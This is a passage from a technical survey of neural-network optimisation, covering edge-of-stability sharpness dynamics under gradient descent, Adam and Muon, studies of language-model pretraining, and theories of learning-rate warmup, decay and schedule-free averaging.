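Training changes the curvature, so measuring it at one point in a run does not guarantee a learning rate that stays safe. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of a VGG network, a convolutional image classifier. Sharpness was 6.3 before training, which puts the learning rate limit of 2/sharpness at about 0.32. Under gradient flow, it rose to a peak of 2,227.6, which lowers the limit to about 0.0009. With a learning rate η above that lower limit, sharpness stops rising near 2/η, so the curvature depends on the learning rate as well as on the network and the data.

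### Steps that overshoot

A step of gradient descent on ½Sx² multiplies x by 1 − ηS, as in the earlier quadratic example. In the table, the learning rate η is fixed at 0.1, so 2/η is 20. The curvature S varies, and x starts at 1.

| Curvature S | Factor per step | Size of x after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
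| 25 | −1.5 | 58 |

Nothing stops the growth above 20, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. At S = 21, x exceeds 13,000 after 100 steps.

### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and computed every gradient on all 5,000. With η = 2/600, sharpness rose through almost the whole run without reaching 600. They call this tendency progressive sharpening.

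At η = 0.01, sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But the run did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling over long stretches despite frequent short rises.

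Another experiment suggests that the learning rate limits the sharpness. After 6,000 steps at η = 2/200, the researchers cut the learning rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit.

Training at a learning rate low enough to avoid the edge of stability is possible but slow. In one comparison using cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one. The descent lemma's guarantee therefore does not cover most of a full-batch run at a practical learning rate.

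### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the oscillations do not grow without limit. A quadratic approximation leaves out the third derivative of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. The effect is visible in a loss with two weights:

f(x, y) = ½(20 + y)x² − y.

The curvature along x is 20 + y. Lowering the last term means raising y, which makes the loss steeper along x, so this term supplies the progressive sharpening. With η = 0.1, a step of gradient descent is

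x ← −(1 + 0.1y)x

y ← y + 0.1 − 0.05x².

| Step | Size of x | Curvature along x | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 | Curvature rises past 2/η |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 | Oscillation grows |
| 20 | 0.59 | 21.9 | Oscillation grows |
| 25 | 1.52 | 22.2 | Curvature peaks |
| 30 | 3.88 | 21.3 | Curvature falls |
| 32 | 4.64 | 19.8 | Curvature is back below 2/η |
| 35 | 3.12 | 17.2 | Oscillation shrinks |
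| 40 | 0.44 | 16.7 | Curvature starts to rise again |

The term −0.05x² comes from the third derivative. Because x is squared, the term lowers y whether x is positive or negative, so its effect accumulates as x oscillates. It outweighs the sharpening once |x| exceeds √2. The curvature then drops below 20, the oscillation dies away, and the cycle starts again. Successive cycles get larger in this example, but they would stay almost the same size if the curvature rose more slowly.

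For a general loss, let S be the sharpness and ∇S its gradient. Damian and colleagues write x for the displacement along the steepest direction and y for the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²),

where α = −∇f · ∇S measures how strongly a step downhill raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². Both equal 1 in the example. The oscillation cancels only the part of the movement that would raise sharpness, and progress continues in the other directions. Gradient descent therefore stays close to a path that lowers the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η.

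The proof assumes that α is positive, so it takes progressive sharpening for granted. It also assumes that only one direction has reached the threshold, whereas networks often have several there at once.

### The threshold for Adam

Adam divides each entry of its averaged gradient by √v + ε, so the raw sharpness does not determine when its steps become unstable. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) approximates Adam over short periods by holding v fixed, which reduces it to gradient descent with momentum on rescaled weights. The relevant curvature is then the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix with entries √v + ε.

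Consider a direction with preconditioned curvature S. Exactly at the limit of stability, the displacement alternates between w and −w, so the rescaled gradient alternates between Sw and −Sw. Adam's running average m must alternate too, which means its previous value was −m:

m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)Sw, so m = Sw(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁).

At β₁ = 0.9, the average is only a nineteenth of the current gradient, because successive gradients nearly cancel. The step ηm has to carry the weight from w to −w, a distance of 2w. This gives ηSw/19 = 2w, or

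S = 38/η.

Adam's stability threshold is 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where η is the learning rate and β₁ is the momentum coefficient. With β₁ = 0.9 and SmolLM3's peak learning rate of 0.0002, the threshold would be 190,000. It applies to curvature after Adam's preconditioning, which divides by √v, so a single weight with √v = 10⁻⁵ reaches it at a raw curvature of 1.9.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch updates, and the preconditioned sharpness settled close to 38/η at each learning rate they tried. When they changed β₁, the preconditioned sharpness changed in line with the formula. The approximation held even at β₂ = 0.9, where v changes quickly, and AdamW behaved similarly. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes settled below the threshold.

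Adam can keep moving into regions of higher raw curvature after it reaches the edge of stability. Larger gradients increase v, which shortens the steps and lets the raw curvature rise further. The threshold therefore limits curvature relative to the recent size of the gradients. The learning rate keeps gradient descent at the edge out of sharp regions, but it constrains Adam less, especially when η or β₂ is small.

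### Central flows

The exact oscillations are hard to predict, particularly when several directions oscillate together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, instead derive a differential equation for the path averaged over the oscillations. With one direction at the edge, this central flow is

dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w stands for all the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The second term is the average push towards lower sharpness. Since sharpness stays at 2/η, the two terms must have opposite and equal effects on it, which leaves only one possible value:

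σ² = 2α/β.

In the two-weight example, this gives σ² = 2. The same value follows from the update for y, because y can return to its starting point after a cycle only if 0.05x² averages 0.1. The full version of the flow handles any number of oscillating directions and reduces to gradient flow when there are none.

The actual loss goes up and down, but the loss along the central flow never rises. When one direction is at the edge of stability, the oscillations add σ²/η to the average loss, so steady progress can be partly obscured in the loss curve.

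Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the flow with real training on six small networks. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer classified a subset of CIFAR-10. A recurrent network, a Transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, learned to sort sequences. The researchers show the match mainly in plots. In the vision Transformer run, the predicted weights stayed close to the actual weights, while the distance between the actual weights and gradient flow kept growing. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each of three directions that were at the edge of stability at the same time.

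They also derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. It bears on Adam's advantage over SGD, because it shows how a method that uses only gradients can respond to curvature. Oscillations are larger in steep directions, so they increase v there and shorten the steps. After v has settled, the diagonal matrix P of inverse step sizes minimises

tr(P) + (1/η²) Σᵢ gᵢ²/Pᵢᵢ,

subject to the condition that no direction is unstable. Here g is the gradient along the flow and tr(P) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term favours large steps. The second counteracts it where the gradient is large, which slows the immediate decrease in loss, but its influence fades as η grows. These step sizes usually lowered the loss faster than the largest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent, though not always.

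RMSProp also lowers the curvature encountered later in training. When the researchers removed the sharpness penalty from the flow, training moved into regions of higher curvature, took shorter steps and progressed more slowly over the long run. A higher learning rate can therefore speed up training indirectly, by steering it to flatter regions where longer steps are stable.

The derivation of the central flow is informal, and its predictions are less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU. They are also less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error, and somewhat less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent. The method covers neither momentum nor random batches, so it does not yet apply to AdamW as language-model developers use it. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) builds on the central-flow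 code to model Adam.

### What small batches change

Random batches can make training unstable at a lower average curvature. Suppose the curvature along some direction is 0 for half of the training examples and 2S for the other half. For a batch of B independent examples, a step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum, on average and ignoring noise in the position of the minimum, by

(1 − ηS)² + η²S²/B.

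This is below 1 only if S < 2/(η(1 + 1/B)). At η = 0.1, the limit on S is 10 for single examples, 16 for batches of four and 19.7 for batches of 64.

The sharpness of the full-batch loss can stay below 2/η even when a run is at the limit of stability. In 2024, Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed measuring batch sharpness instead. This is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. They found that it settles at 2/η for SGD without momentum. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an explanation for why the full-batch sharpness remains lower.

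Momentum raises the limit on sharpness in full-batch training but lowers it when batches are small. With full batches and the usual form of momentum, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum setting. At β = 0.9, this is 3.8/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that with small batches, batch sharpness levels off at 2(1 − β)/η, or 0.2/η at the same setting. Plain SGD has the same threshold at a learning rate of η/(1 − β), which is the total weight that momentum eventually gives each gradient. Momentum helps in the full-batch case because the gradients alternate and cancel, whereas noisy gradients do not alternate regularly.

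### Language models

Direct tests on language models appeared in 2026. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, mostly using AdamW, of models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. A run is at the edge if the simulation is stable up to about the actual learning rate and diverges just above it. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

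Most checkpoints before the learning-rate decay were at the edge, but a large enough cut in the learning rate took a run off it for the rest of training. Runs with small batches also stayed away from the edge after the early phase. The batch size at which the edge appeared was larger for datasets with a larger critical batch size, though this comparison covers only five datasets. At very high learning rates, training went beyond the edge. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulated limit averaged about a tenth of the actual learning rate, and the final loss was worse.

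The simulations needed a correction because the Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. A quadratic decreases without limit along a direction that curves downwards, so the simulated weights diverge at any learning rate. Cai and colleagues added just enough upward curvature to prevent this. The real runs stayed stable without the correction, which is another way the quadratic approximation fails.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about small batches. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and varied the learning rate and batch size in their simulations. At small and medium batch sizes, they found an edge caused by noise, where reducing the batch size can make the simulation diverge, and at large batch sizes, the edge familiar from full-batch training. They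 conclude that most language-model training takes place at one of these two edges.

Meterez and colleagues point out that Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate and so could not separate the two kinds of instability. This limitation does not fully explain the disagreement, because raising the learning rate should also destabilise a run at the noise-driven edge. Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Meterez and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size, while Cai and colleagues adjusted it by a scaling rule. Meterez and colleagues also removed negative curvature by a different method and excluded the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Without that exclusion, nearly all their simulations diverged.

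The two groups also disagree about the size of the negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that after warmup it was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. Meterez and colleagues found that the two were about equal at a batch size of 64, and that the negative curvature was much larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is rarely active neurons, for which v falls almost to zero and Adam's rescaling magnifies any curvature.

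Quadratic approximations are still useful late in training. From the halfway point, the approximation of Meterez and colleagues predicted the decrease in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the run. From the 90% point, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the run, and 10% of the run was the longest period they tested.

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Kalra and colleagues that found progressive sharpening and similar edge-of-stability behaviour in larger models, with up to 7 billion weights, trained with AdamW.

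### Muon

Muon, an optimiser designed for weight matrices, replaces each matrix's averaged gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors and all nonzero singular values near one. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* that Muon trains stably on CIFAR-10 above the sharpness threshold that applies to Adam. They leave its exact stability limit open.

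*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalised sharpness, the greatest curvature over all steps of a given length, with length measured in the optimiser's own norm. For an idealised version of Muon, that norm is the largest singular value of the step. Across the methods tested, generalised sharpness rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η. Training with Muon can therefore exceed Adam's threshold and still be at the edge of stability when curvature is measured using Muon's own norm.

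Chen and colleagues found the same levelling-off when they trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum. But two other signs of the edge did not appear together. On a one-dimensional quadratic, gradient descent at S = 2/η leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses its previous step. In the Muon runs, the expected change in loss per step came close to zero, but successive steps were far from opposite, though larger batches brought them closer to reversal. We can therefore infer little about how the weights move in a Muon run from the fact that it has reached its sharpness limit.

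### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilisation explains why sharpness stops rising near 2/η, but not why it rises. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know the cause of this rise, called progressive sharpening, and in 2024 Cohen, Damian and colleagues still described it as theoretically unexplained.

The multiplication of weights across layers partly explains why sharpness rises during training. For the loss ½(w₁w₂…wₙ − c)² with n equal weights, the sharpness at the minimum is the squared length of the product's gradient, n·c^(2 − 2/n). For c = 10, that is 20 with two weights and about 126 with four. If the weights start small, they have to grow to fit the target, and each one then has a larger effect on the output. Consistent with this, *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that deeper networks sharpen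 more. But sharpening also increases with dataset size and, under SGD, with batch size, neither of which appears in this formula.

The proofs cover only slightly richer cases. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) proves that sharpness rises and later stabilises, and covers the whole path of gradient descent, but only for a minimal model. The paper notes that an earlier analysis of two-layer networks needed extreme width and assumed an upper bound on the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η, if the learning rate η is at least 0.9 and the initial weights lie in narrow ranges.

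A quantitative explanation of sharpening in a realistic network would have to use the architecture, the initial weights and the data to predict a rise in sharpness such as VGG's, from 6.3 to 2,227.6. It would also have to predict α, the rate of sharpening, which central flows take from the network during training. Without such an explanation, researchers can predict roughly where sharpness will settle for a given learning rate, but they can't predict when a run will reach the edge of stability or how high the learning rate can be before training diverges.

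## Learning-rate warmup and decay

In nearly every Transformer recipe, the learning rate starts near zero, rises to a peak during warmup and then decays. Theory now explains the decay fairly well, but researchers still disagree about why warmup helps.

### The common schedules

Let T be the number of steps in the run, W the number of warmup steps and ηₚ the peak learning rate. Linear warmup sets

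ηₜ = ηₚ · t/W for t up to W.

Let s = (t − W)/(T − W) be the fraction of the remaining steps completed since warmup. Cosine decay to a final rate ηₘ and linear decay to zero are then

ηₜ = ηₘ + ½(ηₚ − ηₘ)(1 + cos πs)

ηₜ = ηₚ(1 − s).

Warmup-stable-decay keeps the rate at ηₚ until the last N steps and then uses ηₜ = ηₚ(T − t)/N. The table shows each schedule's learning rate as a percentage of the peak for a run of 100,000 steps, with W = 2,000, N = 10,000 and ηₘ = 0.

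| Step | Cosine | Linear | Warmup-stable-decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25,000 | 87% | 77% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 52% | 51% | 100% |
| 75,000 | 15% | 26% | 100% |
| 90,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 95,000 | 0.6% | 5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learning rates add up to 94,000 times the peak under warmup-stable-decay and about 50,000 times the peak under the other two schedules. Comparing the schedules at the same peak is therefore misleading, and each needs its own tuning.

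The original Transformer's learning rate rose linearly and then fell as 1/√t, according to the survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). With 4,000 warmup steps, the rate would still be at 20% of its peak at step 100,000. Later language models mostly used cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. Defazio (2026) found in *ScheduleFree+* that stopping at a tenth is worse than decaying further, and that a well-tuned cosine schedule at best matches linear decay.

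Cosine and linear decay require engineers to fix the length of the run in advance. Warmup-stable-decay doesn't, because engineers can save the weights while the learning rate is constant, run a short decay from there, and later return to the saved weights to continue training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the emerging standard for pretraining.

### What should make warmup unnecessary

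Transformer training can fail without warmup. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a small translation Transformer with Adam, and the training loss stayed near 10 without warmup but fell below 3 with it. Each proposed explanation of why warmup helps implies a different way to train without it.

| Proposed cause | What should replace warmup |
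|---|---|
| Adam's average of squared gradients comes from too few batches | Estimating the average before the weights move |
| Curvature is too high at the start | A flatter starting point, or an optimiser that takes shorter first steps |
| Early updates change the weights or the model's internal representations too much | A limit on the change that each update makes |
| Curvature falls as the loss falls | A learning rate computed from the current loss |

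### Adam's early averages

Adam divides its updates by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. After one batch with gradient g, the scaling factor is 1/|g|. If g is normally distributed around zero, this factor has infinite variance, because g can be arbitrarily close to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed that warmup works by keeping steps short until v is reliable.

To test this, they froze the weights for 2,000 steps and updated only v. Training then succeeded without warmup. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which caps the scaling factor, also prevented the failure but gave a much worse result.

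The variance argument has a gap, however, because unreliable averages can distort the direction of an early update but don't make it huge. On the first step the size of g cancels, so the weight moves by η no matter how small g is. Over the first ten steps, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a weight can't move by more than about 1.05η per step.

Liu and colleagues also designed RAdam, which multiplies the learning rate by a correction for the variance. This correction depends only on β₂ and the step number, so it acts as a built-in warmup. At β₂ = 0.999, it brings the learning rate to 83% of its full value after 2,000 steps. At 0.95, the usual value for language models, it reaches 98% after only 100 steps. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, found that this short warmup was not enough for a GPT-2 model trained with β₂ =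 0.95, which suggests that unreliable averages were not the main problem there.

### High curvature at the start

Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that warmup moves training from regions of high curvature into flatter ones that tolerate a higher learning rate. In their classification experiments, warmup improved stability as much as normalisation layers or specially designed initialisations did.

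In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) extended this explanation to Adam and Transformers. They describe two ways in which sharpness falls during warmup. In some networks it falls by itself early in training, and warmup only has to keep the learning rate low until then. In others it tends to rise, so the increasing learning rate soon crosses the stability limit. Self-stabilisation, the mechanism behind the edge of stability, then pushes sharpness back down.

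Networks that start in a flat region should need less warmup, and this held for SGD. Some image classifiers with small initial outputs reached their best accuracy without warmup. In other cases, accuracy depended mainly on the peak learning rate and little on warmup length. Warmup mostly widened the range of peak rates that worked.

With Adam, even networks that started in flat regions had high initial preconditioned sharpness, which is the curvature after Adam's rescaling. In one fully connected network it began at around a million, while the stability limit later in training was 38,000 at the learning rate used. Adam magnifies the curvature when it divides by entries of the first gradient that are close to zero. The high sharpness appeared with full-batch gradients, which contain no sampling noise, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause.

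Kalra and Barkeshli then changed the starting value of v from zero to the square of the first gradient, and removed the correction for starting at zero. At β₂ = 0.999, this makes the first step about 32 times shorter. The modified Adam worked at higher learning rates and performed at least as well as RAdam. Filling v with random values of the same overall size also helped, even though they contain no information about individual gradients. These results favour high curvature over unreliable averages as the explanation, though the experiments used fairly small models and datasets.

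Adam benefits from a longer warmup than SGD does, possibly because a burst of large gradients early in training stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, for a long time and keeps later steps short. Adam's results therefore get worse at learning rates well below those that make training fail.

### Updates that change too much

Kosson and colleagues investigated which measure of update size warmup needs to control. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 5,000 steps, using a schedule in which warmup length did not affect the peak learning rate or the decay. Without warmup, the loss fell faster at first but ended higher, and slightly longer training did not close the gap.

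Adam's correction for starting its momentum at zero assumes that successive gradients agree. If they are unrelated, the correction makes the first update about 4.4 times too long at β₁ = 0.9. To control for update length, Kosson and colleagues first replaced AdamW with a sign-based optimiser whose updates have a fixed length. This reduced the benefit of warmup, but much of it remained.

Next they controlled the angle by which each update turns a neuron's weight vector, because an update of fixed length turns a short vector more than a long one. The benefit shrank again but did not disappear.

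The remaining benefit seems to come from how much an update changes the neurons' outputs. For a single example, a neuron's gradient points along that example's input. In a batch of B examples, an update of length one has a component of about 1/√B along each example's gradient if the gradients are unrelated, and a component of one if they all point the same way. At the batch size of 480 used here, an update of the same length can change a neuron's output up to 22 times as much when the gradients are aligned as when they are unrelated. The gradients were most aligned at the start of training.

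When Kosson and colleagues scaled each update according to the measured agreement, warmup no longer helped, but the final loss was slightly worse. Raising the momentum to 0.98 and shrinking the first updates removed the need for warmup, provided the optimiser also controlled the angle. They still recommend a short warmup in practice.

This account partly overlaps with the curvature explanation. If normalisation follows a layer, halving the layer's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged but doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Adam's update stays the same length, so it rotates the weight vector about twice as far. Small initial weights can therefore appear as high sharpness in one analysis and as large rotations in another.

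### Curvature that falls with the loss

Alimisis and colleagues, whose condition bounds curvature by H₀ + H₁(f − f*), derive a learning rate for gradient descent from it:

η = 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(f − f*)).

With H₀ = H₁ = 1, the learning rate rises from 1/210 when the loss is 10 above its minimum to 1/10 at the minimum. A constant rate has to be safe at the start, so it is about 21 times too small at the end. For losses with some convex-like structure, the high initial curvature provably adds only a fixed number of steps when the rate rises. With a constant rate, the high initial loss multiplies the total number of steps.

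The experiments used a simplified rule that sets the learning rate to ηₚ/max(1, f/C), where ηₚ is the peak rate, f is the current loss and C is a tuned threshold. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss near 10.8, so at C = 4 the rate starts at 37% of its peak and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. On language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, this rule did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both beat training without warmup. These runs used Adam or AdamW, which the theorems do not cover.

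The linear relation between curvature and loss holds only early in training. Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, measured the relation over full runs with Muon, Lion (a sign-based optimiser) and normalised SGD, and found that a quadratic fits better. Writing Δ for the gap f − f* and D for a bound on the distance to the solution, they derive

η = Δ / (D(K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²)).

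This rate rises and then falls as the gap shrinks. With D = K₀ = K₂ = 1 and K₁ = 0, it is 0.10 at a gap of 10, 0.50 at a gap of 1, and 0.10 again at a gap of 0.1. The learning rate has to shrink as the weights approach the solution because these optimisers take steps whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Gradient noise doesn't cause this decay, since the theorem assumes exact gradients. A practical version of the rule, which needs an estimate of f*, matched or beat the best hand-tuned warmup on language models.

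None of these explanations yet predicts how many warmup steps a large run needs, though the number can matter. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that when warmup took up only 1–5% of a run, results were too noisy to show how the best learning rate changes with model width. The pattern became clearer at 10%.

### A river between steep walls

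In 2024, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed an explanation of learning-rate decay in which the loss landscape resembles a river valley, with the river sloping gently downhill between steep walls. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also makes them bounce between the walls, which keeps the loss high. When the rate falls, the weights settle towards the river and the loss drops.

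A loss with two weights shows the effect:

f(x, y) = 50y² − 0.1x.

The river runs along x. Suppose the gradient for y contains random noise with standard deviation 10, and training starts at x = y = 0. The table gives the average result after 10,000 steps of SGD without momentum.

| Learning rate | Change along the river | Height on the walls | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
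| 0.001 throughout | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 for the last 100 steps | −0.99 | 0.03 | −0.96 |

The high rate makes ten times as much progress along the river, but noise keeps half of that progress from showing in the loss until the rate falls. After only 1,000 steps, the loss would be 0.40 at the high rate and 0.02 at the low one, so an engineer comparing them then would wrongly choose the low rate.

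This effect can also occur without noise. In Schmidt's noiseless quadratic, 24 steps with sizes above the stability limit made progress along the flat direction, but this progress showed in the loss only after the last, shorter step.

The picture explains why a short decay at the end can be enough, but not how long the decay should be, which depends on the noise and the curvature of the walls.

### A bound on the final loss

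Convex optimisation theory gives a more quantitative account. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Suppose the starting weights are at distance D from a minimum, and stochastic gradients have a root-mean-square length of G throughout. Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023 that the final weights of SGD then satisfy

E f(θ_T) − f* ≤ (D² + G²Σₜηₜ²) / (2Σₜηₜ) + (G²/2) Σₖ (ηₖ / Σₜ﹥ₖηₜ) · (Σₜ≥ₖηₜ² / Σₜ≥ₖηₜ),

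with k running from 1 to T − 1. The part before the plus sign is the classical bound for an average of the weights over the run. The rest is the extra cost of using the final weights instead. With a constant rate η, this cost is ηG²/2 times the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1), which is about 12 for 100,000 steps.

The table evaluates the bound for 100,000 steps without warmup, using the peak learning rate that makes it smallest for each schedule.

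| Schedule | Best peak rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound on the final excess loss, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Constant, then linear decay over the last 10% | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| Linear decay throughout | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Linear decay minimises the bound when gradient lengths stay constant. The order in the table agrees with Defazio's language-model experiments, in which linear decay consistently beat warmup-stable-decay. Linear decay also used the higher peak rate, 0.0035 compared with 0.0025 in one comparison on a 500-million-weight model.

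The bound also describes the course of a run. For the schedule in the middle row, it is 4.2 when the decay starts at step 90,000 and falls to 2.3 by the end. Defazio reports that Fabian Schaipp and colleagues showed in 2025 that such bounds predict the shape of real loss curves under warmup-stable-decay, including the sudden drop during the decay.

### Why a convex theory can fit

The loss of a Transformer is not convex, and engineers train with AdamW rather than SGD, but two features of the bound make its agreement with practice less surprising. The bound does not contain the smoothness constant L, so it avoids the infinite L that undermines the descent lemma. It uses only the norm of the gradients, which stays fairly steady after warmup. In one of Defazio's runs with AdamW and linear decay, the gradient norm changed by about 25% outside the warmup.

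The proof also uses convexity only to compare the points that the run visits with one another and with the solution, so the loss can have any shape elsewhere. Defazio cites evidence that the loss is roughly convex along the path of a warmup-stable-decay run. The river-valley example is convex, so the two accounts of decay are compatible.

However, agreement in shape is a weaker test than predicting the loss itself. Nobody knows D or f* before a run, and an upper bound can have the right shape while lying far above the actual loss. For the shapes to match, real runs must resemble the worst case closely enough that the gap between the bound and the loss stays roughly proportional. They may do so because weights bouncing between steep walls behave much like SGD on a function with a sharp crease, where gradients do not shrink near the minimum and only a lower learning rate stops the bouncing.

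The theory does not explain warmup. Because curvature does not appear in the bound, a high rate at the start adds no extra penalty, and the best schedule starts at its peak. If gradient lengths vary, the classical part of the bound is smallest when the rate is proportional to 1/‖g‖², which would produce a warmup if gradients started long and then shrank. But Alimisis and colleagues point out that gradients sometimes grow early in training, and this rule would then lower the rate while practitioners raise it.

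### Predicting the loss curve

Another approach fits a formula to real runs. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives the loss at every step as a combination of power laws that depend on the whole schedule. After being fitted to at most three runs, with constant, cosine and two-stage schedules, the formula accurately predicted the loss curves of other schedules, including warmup-stable-decay. The researchers also used it to search for better schedules.

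They show that such a law arises on quadratic losses if the curvatures and the noise in different directions follow certain power laws. The river valley picture suggests an explanation, because after a cut in the learning rate the weights settle along a direction with curvature c in roughly 1/(ηc) steps. If the valley has many walls of different steepness, the weights settle first along the steepest and more slowly along the others, so the total loss can fall as a power of time. The law's constants still have to be estimated from training runs.

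### Averaging instead of decay

Decay suppresses noise by shortening the steps, and averaging the weights over time can also suppress it. In the two-weight example, the average over all 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 lies almost at the bottom of the walls. But it is only halfway along the distance travelled, so its loss is −0.50, no better than that of the final weights.

Schedule-free learning, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average during training as well as at the end. It keeps two sets of weights, z and x, and computes gradients at a mixture of them:

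y = (1 − β)z + βx, with β often 0.9

z ← z − η · (optimiser's step, using the gradient at y)

x ← (1 − 1/t)x + (1/t)z.

The final model is x, and the learning rate stays constant after warmup. According to Schmidt, the AdamW version was the only method to beat the AdamW baseline in the self-tuning track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition.

The original method fell behind AdamW on language models when batches were large. *Through the River* (2025) changed how quickly old weights lose influence in the average. Defazio tested this change in 2026 and found that restoring Adam's own momentum, which the 2024 version had removed, worked better.

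Long runs exposed another problem. Weight decay and normalisation keep z at a roughly constant length, so its successive values lie near the surface of a sphere and their average, x, lies inside it. Because x is shorter, its gradients are larger, which effectively speeds up learning when it should not. ScheduleFree+, the 2026 version, corrects this by dividing the learning rate by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. It sets the numerator from the current loss, so the learning rate needs no tuning.

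Defazio compared ScheduleFree+ with tuned linear decay on models with 120 million to 2 billion weights. With 1,000 training tokens per weight, ScheduleFree+ reached a lower loss on every model tested, up to 1 billion weights. On the smallest model, linear decay needed a 45% longer run to match that loss. With 100 tokens per weight, linear decay did better on the 2-billion-weight model, and with 20 it was slightly ahead on the larger models. SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700 tokens per weight, so the 1,000-token runs are closer to current practice in length, though they used smaller models.

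The method still requires some scheduling choices. It needs warmup, and in the best long runs β increased gradually from 0.8 to 0.965 over a planned length. Defazio reports that long runs without this increase also beat the scheduled baselines.

Its loss curves are unusually regular. Convex theory gives a worst-case rate of 1/√t for averaged weights, and Defazio fitted a/√(t + b) + c to the loss of a 500-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. He used only the data from 5% to 15% of the run and obtained a = 20.3, b = 377 and c = 2.07. The curve closely matched the remaining 85% of the run, but the fitted loss fell by only about 0.09 over that period, from 2.22 to 2.13.

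## Normalisation, residual connections and training instabilities

A learning-rate schedule cannot fix a layer that receives almost no signal or gradient. Residual connections and normalisation keep both at a usable size, but attention logits can still grow out of control, and the loss can still jump late in a run.

### Signals and gradients through 64 layers

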